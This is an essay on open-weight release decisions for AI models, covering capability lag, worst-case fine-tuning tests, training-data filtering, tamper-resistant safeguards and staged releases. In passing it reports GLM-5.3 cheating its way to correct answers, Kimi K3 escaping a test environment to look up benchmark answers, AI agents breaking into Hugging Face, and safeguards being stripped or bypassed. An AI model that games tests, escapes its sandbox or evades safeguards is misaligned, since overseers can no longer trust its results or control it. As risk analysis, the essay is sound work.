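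Releasing the weights would permanently remove the provider's remaining control. This matters little if the closed model's safeguards barely work and the provider doesn't monitor use, but it matters a lot if bypassing the safeguards takes skill and each bypass works for only a few days.

**An equal open-weight model will probably arrive soon.** Withholding weights then delays open access to the capability until that model arrives. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Another developer with an equal model could have delayed open access by 12 days by withholding its own weights. A dated promise is much stronger evidence than a general expectation that somebody will catch up. If a developer thinks a match is equally likely to come in 4 months or in 12, withholding would delay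 open access by an average of 8 months.

Even a short delay can help if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before malicious actors had a similar model. But maintainers have been much slower to patch vulnerabilities than defenders have been to find them.

### How the estimate goes wrong

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which makes the lag look shorter and withholding look less useful. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private. If a model's ranking drops like this on new questions, its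 public scores are a poor basis for deciding on a release.

A model may also get the right answer by cheating. GLM-5.3 did so in some of Irregular's tests, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Evaluators can catch this only by reading how the model reached its answers.

Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, for example by finding good instructions or giving it better tools. An evaluator who does too little of it will think open-weight models are further behind than they are, and so overestimate how much time withholding would gain. When CAISI left out Z.AI's recommended instructions, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. Counting refusals as failures can also make a model look less capable than it is. V4-Pro declined some of AISI's tasks at first but did them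 when the testers asked again. If such small changes raise a score noticeably, the evaluator has probably not found the model's limit.

The forecast can also become circular. Suppose one company releases its weights because it expects a rival to release an equally capable model next month, and the rival releases its weights because it expects the same of the first company. Both forecasts come true, though neither company would have released its weights alone. To detect this, a reviewer can check whether people can already download the rival model that a developer cites. If they can't, the reviewer should ask whether the rival would still release it if this developer held back.

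Developers can also raise the danger gradually if each justifies its release by pointing to the previous one. If every release is 10% better at some dangerous task than the best open-weight model so far, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the ability is 2.6 times what it was. AISI found a similar pattern between July and December, when the lag barely changed but the best open-weight model became much better at hacking. A reviewer will see this growth by also comparing each new model with the open-weight models that were available on a fixed earlier date.

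## Second step: testing and reducing the worst the weights can do

Before launching a closed model, a developer can test it roughly as customers will use it, with its refusals and filters in place. For an open-weight model, that test doesn't cover the users of greatest concern, who can remove the safeguards and retrain the model before using it.

What needs measuring is the most dangerous model that a capable adversary could make out of the file. A worst-case test goes roughly like this:

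1. The developer picks a harm and a threshold, for example giving a novice real help with making a known pathogen.
2. It decides how much money, skill and data to assume the adversary has.
3. It plays the adversary on a private copy, removing the refusals and training the model to be as good as possible at the dangerous task.
4. It compares the result with the threshold, and with what people can already get elsewhere.
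5. If the result is too high, it changes the model and tests it again, or keeps the weights.

### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify.

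The OpenAI researchers imagined an adversary who understands machine learning and can collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The last condition makes sense because anyone who could do that would not need OpenAI's weights.

OpenAI first made a copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. The company then trained this copy further in biology and in hacking, using its most effective training methods. It left out a third danger it tracks, AI that improves AI systems, because gpt-oss was nowhere near the threshold.

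The baselines were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), OpenAI's closed model o3 and, where scores existed, human experts. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone might get from it by bypassing its safeguards.

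In biology the extra training helped a good deal, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but by small margins. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

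The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on harder ones meant for professionals, where any improvement was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, succeeded in any of the five simulated networks without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge.

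More attempts would raise the model's success rate, but slowly. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model was below High in both areas. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release.

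OpenAI also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had asked only for ones it could carry out within 14 business days, a tight limit for a test meant to justify a permanent release. To its credit, OpenAI listed both the recommendations it adopted and the ones it did not.

### Inkling and GLM-5.2

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that Inkling was behind the frontier, so the company mainly asked whether the release would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful ability easier to use.

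The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, many other kinds of misuse, and harmful requests that mixed text, images and audio in 17 languages. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested it before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous help with weapons or hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage by the model.

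According to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case, using variants with their refusals suppressed to find out what the model could do without safeguards. The lab concluded that releasing Inkling was not likely to add material risk.

This was a weaker test than OpenAI's. Suppressing refusals shows what a model can already do, but OpenAI also trained its model to get better at the dangerous tasks. The model card gives scores for how well the published version handles harmful requests but none for dangerous capabilities, so readers cannot check that comparison from the card.

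The conclusion is still plausible, because GLM-5.2 was already available to download and was probably a better open-weight model for hacking than Inkling. By Thinking Machines' own figures, GLM-5.2 beat Inkling on all seven tests of reasoning and coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding agents, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling scored 63.8%.

They would not have needed to remove much from it either. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

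Refusals that an expert can remove still stop people who aren't experts, at least until somebody posts an altered copy. Unskilled users had access to GLM-5.2's full ability from the first day. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 also shows that an evaluator cannot compare two models' abilities if one of them refuses the tasks. OpenAI could avoid this problem with o3 because it owned the model, but outside evaluators usually need the developer's help.

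### Measuring marginal risk

Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask anyone who thinks open models are dangerous to name a specific threat, then establish how serious it already is with existing tools such as search engines, and how well existing defences cope. The remaining steps are to assess how much risk open models add and how easily defenders could adapt.

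Marginal risk is therefore a difference between two measurements, and an error in either one affects it. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with existing tools, and 13 out of another 100 complete it when they also have the new model. The difference is 3 points, but its margin of error is about 9 points either way. Reducing that margin to 3 points would require roughly 870 people in each group.

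OpenAI's worst-case study tested models instead of people, which is much cheaper. But most of its tests were harmless stand-ins for steps toward a weapon or an attack, and nobody knows exactly how much more harm a model could do if it scored a few points higher on them.

The baseline models also need as much retraining effort as the new model. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not its competitors, so it underestimated what an adversary could do with them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. That error makes a release decision more cautious. But a developer that tested its own model as published, against rivals that somebody had already retrained, could make a harmful release look harmless.

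A version of o3 without refusals is a poor baseline for marginal risk, because ordinary users could not get it. A developer that treats it as already available will underestimate how much risk its own release adds.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that looking only at marginal risk lets danger build up gradually, as described under the first step. The fourth step covers how small a marginal risk has to be to justify a release.

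### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If the worst case is too harmful, the developer can try to make it less so. One way is data filtering, which removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch on the same general data, with and without text related to biological threats.

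The stronger filter removed any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A milder version sent flagged documents in the final phase to a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% just by always choosing the longest of the four options, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and filtering had not reduced their general abilities.

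The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had left out, using about 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and were given safeguards afterwards.

That protection was circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing when it meets a harmful subject. It is one of several attempts at tamper-resistant training, which aims to make safeguards survive changes to the weights. The two approaches failed in different places:

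| What the user does | Model with filtered data | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions | Knows little | Reveals little |
| Trains the model on unrelated text | Still knows little | Protection soon fails |
| Trains it on the missing biology | Held for up to 10,000 steps | Protection fails much sooner |
| Supplies a text that contains the answer | Uses the text and answers | Mostly fails to answer |
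| Retrains it and supplies the text | Answers | Answers |

The last two rows show the main limit of filtering. A model that has never learned a fact can still read it in a document and apply it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the document, the user could find it without the model, so the model may not add much. This is less reassuring when the user needs the model's help to understand the document.

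Circuit breaking and filtering worked better together than either did alone, but no combination withstood attacks that used both retraining and supplied text. The researchers also taught a model false biology, but this did no better than filtering and often made matters worse.

O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which other researchers undid earlier tamper-resistance protections with a few hundred training steps or fewer. One well-known method also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Developers should therefore not count on tamper-resistant training to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, though it may add some protection when used with a filter.

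It is uncertain how far the good result for filtering carries over to frontier models. The models in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, compared with Inkling's 975 billion, and the questions tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a project. Thinking Machines Lab, which wants to pursue filtering, concedes that a model with strong general reasoning may work out what its developer left out. The attack was also small, taking about 17 hours on two chips, and the adversary OpenAI imagined could have paid for far more.

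Limited filtering may achieve nothing. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount from several other biology datasets. When Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that halving, they found no clear difference in biology. They draw the hopeful inference that an adversary might not gain much by putting the material back, since removing it made so little difference.

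### What Moonshot's filter was worth

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology, because the same knowledge that lets a model write secure software also helps it attack software. Moonshot still tried to filter it out with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model roughly 400 times the size of the ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

As Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training, it found its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both from the version it meant to release and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would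 "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot then compared versions with and without the cuts on an unpublished in-house test. The model received the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and had three attempts to build a working exploit. Constantin gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
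| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3. The cuts removed about a sixth of that gain. The rest of the growth in hacking ability survived, apparently because it came with general programming skill.

An attacker could make up some of the difference by making more attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the released model would reach 90.5% with four or five attempts instead of three. But some tasks are probably beyond the filtered model however often it tries, so the cuts may hinder an attacker more than this estimate implies.

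The cuts were most valuable when measured against what was already available. If Moonshot's figures are right, they moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from ahead of V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, to behind it. At least on this test, the release therefore didn't improve on the exploit-writing already openly available. The cuts may have done less to limit longer operations. AISI compared the released model with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and no earlier open-weight model had done as well as the released one. Neither model completed the hardest network.

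Outsiders cannot repeat Moonshot's comparison, because the company released only the filtered model and has not published the test. It would help if Moonshot reported both versions' scores on a test that others can run, such as ExploitBench, on which NIST gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%. Still, Moonshot published what its model could do without a safeguard, which developers seldom do, and others could usefully do the same.

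As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether the cuts last. Moonshot's figures describe the model as released, with no retraining. *Deep Ignorance* offers only limited evidence that the cuts would last, because its models had never seen the filtered material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new model presumably still contains whatever Kimi K3 learned about security in its original training. An adversary would be improving a skill the model already has, using widely available material about software flaws.

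However, few groups could retrain a model with almost three trillion parameters, and good exercises to train it on are hard to build. A government could do it, though, and might then share or lose the retrained model.

The 90.5% score is therefore more useful for a worst-case assessment, because it measures the model when trained with the security material included. Until a test shows that an adversary could not restore that performance, a cautious reviewer should judge the release as though the cuts had not been made. The cuts still help against people who only run the weights unmodified.

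### How a model can pass and still be dangerous

The test may be too weak to find the danger. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were small and had gaps. For example, the data included many cipher-breaking puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple tools and did not try restoring the material that OpenAI had filtered out. A developer that wants to release has little reason to look harder once the result is reassuring, so it matters whether outside testers can choose their own methods and how much time they get.

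A safeguard may look durable because its testers did not try hard enough to break it. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well when the researchers only asked questions and tried adversarial prompts, but training on ordinary text, with no harmful intent, was enough to expose a difference between them. When a developer says that a safeguard resists tampering, a reviewer should ask how much retraining it survived, who did the retraining, and whether they also gave the model access to outside information.

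The model may also become more capable after its release, although the weights stay the same, because people write better software for running AI agents, such as programs that keep track of a long task and divide it among several copies of a model. Wallace and colleagues cite studies in which such programs improved performance at hacking, and say that their own set-up was simpler. Their most reassuring result is that gpt-oss failed at hacking, but it failed largely because it managed its time badly and gave up too early, and better software can partly correct both problems.

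A worst-case result can therefore become outdated while the released weights remain usable. A developer can allow for this by testing with the best agent software available and by refusing to release a model that falls only just below the threshold. Nobody can reliably say how far below the threshold a model should be. The margin should probably be wider for hacking, where agent software improves quickly, than for a task that depends mainly on facts the model never learned, though a user may one day supply those facts.

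## Third step: releasing in stages, and what staging has achieved

A developer that has tested its model privately knows something about what people could do with it, but much less about what they will do. It can learn more by widening access in steps and deciding before each step whether to continue. A staged release is also meant to give defenders time to prepare and the developer a chance to stop.

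Developers have staged their releases in different ways. OpenAI published GPT-2 one size at a time, and lost control of each smaller version once it was published. Meta offered LLaMA to researchers first. Moonshot and Z.AI ran their recent models on their own servers before publishing the weights, so they kept control of the models during the early stage.

Tse and colleagues recommend staging for models of intermediate risk. In their scheme, a developer releases a "green zone" model outright and suspends the release of a "red zone" model. For a "yellow zone" model, the developer can offer access through an API while it evaluates whether to release the weights, or give vetted researchers access first. A developer that stages a release has accepted that the model needs precautions, so it should be able to say what those precautions achieved.

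To judge what a staged release achieved, we need to know what the developer held back and for how long, what people did in the meantime, what they learned, and whether those lessons affected the next decision.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a short prompt with several fluent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version on November 5.

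Outside partners studied the model in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible its writing was. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time. In its November 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI said that detection needed support from other methods, such as human judgement. Suppose a website receives 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 95 machine-written articles but also flag 495 written by people, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

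OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because the Cornell ratings showed only a small gain in credibility over the 774-million-parameter version. But the gain was small partly because OpenAI had chosen a recent baseline. The full model was 0.84 points more credible than what was public in July, but only 0.19 points more credible than what was public in September. Each stage raised the baseline and so made the next look safer, as happens with a series of ever-better open-weight models.

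By then, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It came out in August, so for about the last ten weeks of the staged release, OpenAI was withholding a model that people could already get in a similar form.

Many machine-learning researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. They also complained that withholding the model hurt academics, who might have studied it, more than well-funded propagandists, who could rebuild it. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The more likely explanation is that GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals, though the staging may have worked.

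OpenAI offered its next large language model, GPT-3, only through an API, and did not publish a large language model's weights again until gpt-oss in 2025. By the time it released GPT-3, the company also had a business to build, so it is hard to say how much its experience with GPT-2 influenced these decisions.

### LLaMA: a file that leaked in a week

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023. Researchers at universities, companies, governments and charities could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Approved applicants downloaded the weights. On March 3 somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the weights.

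A week was too short for Meta to learn much about misuse, but the episode showed that vetting people does little good if any one of them can pass the file on. In July 2023 Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available to almost anyone, including for commercial use. The leak had weakened the case for restricting access, although Meta also had business reasons for opening its models.

### Mythos Preview: defenders first

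Anthropic has never offered to publish the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, but it has made the best-documented attempt to use a release stage for defence. Its results are therefore useful to anyone planning such a stage before an open release.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme it started instead, in which eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It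 added about 150 organisations on June 2, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic also scanned open-source software and found flaws including one in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to put up a fake bank website that looked genuine to a browser. The maintainers have since fixed it.

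Only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November 2 had a known patch. Between May 22 and November 2, according to its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws, while maintainers released about 530 patches. The number of reported flaws without a known patch therefore tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

These counts need some care:

- They include flaws that other Claude models found.
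- Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some may be false alarms.
- A patch counts once the maintainer releases it, whether or not anybody installs it.
- Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the fix.
- The counts leave out the partners' own software, for which Anthropic has published no overall patch rate.

Companies seem to patch their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own programs. Volunteer maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The head start was therefore most useful to large companies with security teams and least useful to small projects whose code those companies often use.

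A handful of unauthorized users also gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that hackers had stolen from another company to guess where the model was. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that they had affected its core systems.

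This was a smaller failure than the LLaMA leak, because the group could use the model but did not have the weights, and Anthropic could shut them out once it knew. But the group still had access when journalists reported the breach about two weeks later. A developer that keeps control of its model can't shut out an intruder until it notices them. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a breach was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

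### How long the defenders' lead lasted

Open-weight models took about four to seven months to come near Mythos Preview, depending on the test:

| Open-weight model | Days after April 7 | How close it came |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 111 | Completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 1 of 10 attempts; Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 143 | Scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.AI's test; Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's |
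| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 | Performed about as well as the later Mythos 5 in AISI's tests |

The figure for Mythos Preview's network attacks comes from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Each count of days ends on the date the model's weights were published.

Defenders had a shorter lead over attackers who used closed models. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump in hacking ability that same month, so an attacker who could get round a closed model's safeguards may not have had to wait for open weights.

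Anthropic opened a model of this class to the public after 63 days. On May 22 it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it launched Fable 5, its first Mythos-tier model for general use (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It added new safeguards for the launch, so its earlier caution had affected how it released the model. When Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards within days, Anthropic could still withdraw the model and strengthen them.

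It still has separate levels of access. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, which give them access to strong hacking abilities with fewer automatic blocks.

### Kimi K3: a test in the second week

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own servers on July 16, 2026, and said it would publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI used the gap to test the model together and published their results on July 23.

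UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the simulated company network. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks. The best models did so in 20 on average. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

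Kimi K3's results were reassuring compared with those of closed models, but less so compared with those of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking that June, which had reached only step 11. The release would therefore let people run a noticeably better hacking tool on their own machines, and the testers had found no refusals that would slow down even an unskilled user.

*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot went ahead and released the weights as promised, under a restrictive licence, and Forkast gives the date as July 27. The four days between the assessment and the release were enough for Moonshot to cancel the release if the results had been bad, but too few to retrain the model and have the institutes test it again.

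Kimi K3's weights were already public when, according to Constantin, the model drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Testers can use an eleven-day stage to answer questions they already know to ask, but they have little chance to discover new ones.

Moonshot AI used almost the same timetable for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It promised the weights within twelve days of opening the service, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on November 5. The company had removed hacking material from the training data before launch, so this safeguard did not depend on delaying the weights. Maier pointed out that outsiders could not check Moonshot's figures until the weights were released. AISI published its assessment in December, too late to affect the release.

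### GLM-5.3: two weeks for safety

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

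The concern was hacking. In its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI writes that the model's hacking ability developed faster than it had expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws. But the surprise, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was how much better the model also became at exploiting them.

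News reports disagree about which American model GLM-5.3 beat. eWeek names Mythos 5 and Axios names Fable 5. The model card labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but the scores are the same in all of them:

| Test, as run or reported by Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws in Chrome's code | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
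| ExploitGym: exploits built within six hours, out of 869 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym by about 11 of 1,507 tasks in a single run, which is too few to mean anything. It was far behind on the other two tests. The headlines about a Chinese model overtaking American ones at hacking were therefore accurate, at most, about finding flaws.

It is also unclear who could use GLM-5.3 during the two weeks. Axios reports that only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. eWeek reports that Z.AI restricted only the sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. eWeek's account fits better with *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which lists the model as available through Z.AI's API and subscriptions while the weights were still pending. The weights themselves were on neither of the two main hosting sites on August 18, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

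On the day of the announcement, Z.AI also opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Of these, 53 were public and 2,383 were under embargo (news.baeke.info, 2026). The company had worked with Chinese security teams on the flaws before the launch, so some maintainers may have had more than two weeks' warning.

Z.AI published the weights on August 28, two weeks after the announcement. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) describes the licence as close to the permissive MIT licence, with one unusual condition. A company that sells access to AI models and has revenue of more than $10 billion in twelve months must pass a security review by Z.AI before using the model commercially. The condition affects only the largest cloud companies and would not stop criminals, who would ignore the licence.

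Z.AI has published very little about what the two weeks accomplished. The model card describes the company's benchmark methods in detail but omits the results of the safety review, what the partners found, and what changed as a result. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge the effect of the delay. Researchers at Anthropic later got past the safeguards with simple techniques at least 64% of the time.

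Cornelißen also doubts that publishing the weights helped attackers as much as headlines suggested. Even the most compressed version of the model takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone with the hardware to run it could have paid for API access. That is a fair point about cost, but Z.AI can close the account of someone who misuses the API, and it acknowledged that it would have no control over the published weights.

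### The cases compared

| Model | What the developer held back | For how long | What happened meanwhile | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The three larger sizes | Up to 9 months | Partners studied credibility and misuse; students rebuilt the largest size | Released the last size; offered GPT-3 only through an API |
| LLaMA | The weights, except from approved researchers | About a week, until the leak | Researchers downloaded the file | Released Llama 2 openly |
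| Mythos Preview | General access | 63 days, until Fable 5 | Partners found over 10,000 serious flaws | Opened Fable 5 with new safeguards; kept the weights |
| Kimi K3 | The weights | 11 days | AISI and CAISI tested its hacking | Released the weights on time; cut hacking material from the next model |
| GLM-5.3 | The weights | 14 days | Vetted partners tested it, with no published results | Released the weights on time |
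| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The weights | 12 days | The public used the hosted service | Released the weights on time |

In the Kimi K3 row, Moonshot became more careful with its next model, and said this was because it had seen hacking ability rise during its own training. The joint assessment may have encouraged the company or made no difference, so the row is not clear evidence that outside testing succeeded.

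### Whether a developer would ever stop

OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.AI promised or planned a final release stage four times in total, and carried it out each time. Meta lost control of its model weights before it could decide on a final stage, and Anthropic had never promised to release Mythos Preview.

Four cases are too few to prove that developers never cancel a release. If they cancelled one release in five, four in a row would still go ahead about 41% of the time. A developer that gets bad results may also cancel before announcing anything, and outsiders would not know to count that case.

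The timetables are a better reason for doubt. Moonshot gave the date for Kimi K3's weights before AISI and CAISI had finished testing, and Z.AI announced the length of its delay before completing its review. Neither appears to have said in advance what result would make it withhold the weights. Once customers and cloud companies have prepared for a release date, a developer that wants to stop has to disappoint them, with no agreed standard to justify stopping.

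A developer could instead announce a condition, for example that it will publish the weights only if an outside tester finds the retrained model no better at building exploits than the best open-weight model. It could still give an earliest date. Customers would find this less convenient, but they would know from the start that the weights might not be published.

### What defenders can do in two weeks

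Two weeks is long enough to test a model. AISI and CAISI published useful results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, even though Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run.

It is also long enough to fix some flaws. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can only cover patched flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Organisations must then install the patches, and Moody's found that they take a median of about three months to do so for flaws that attackers are known to use.

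So two weeks is enough time for a company with its own security team to do something useful, but not for the internet as a whole. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, the company's ledger still had 2,383 flaws under embargo. Two weeks later, anyone with the hardware could download the model and use it to look for the same flaws. An embargo can continue after a patch, so maintainers may have already patched some of them. For the rest, the release probably made the embargo less safe.

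The delay also kept the model from defenders who had no special access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models' guardrails had blocked its requests, Axios reports. A small organisation that faced the same problem in late August and was unwilling to send its records to Z.AI would have had to use the older model. The loss from a two-week delay is modest, but it would grow if the stage lasted the months that most people need to install patches.

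### Is the delay marketing?

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is good publicity, as OpenAI's critics complained in 2019. In April 2026 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, made the same complaint about a competitor, calling Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

Some of the evidence supported the sceptics at first. VulnCheck found it odd that Anthropic claimed thousands of serious flaws but had publicly identified only one. In June, Anthropic's ledger listed just 27 fixed flaws and had gone nearly three weeks without an addition.

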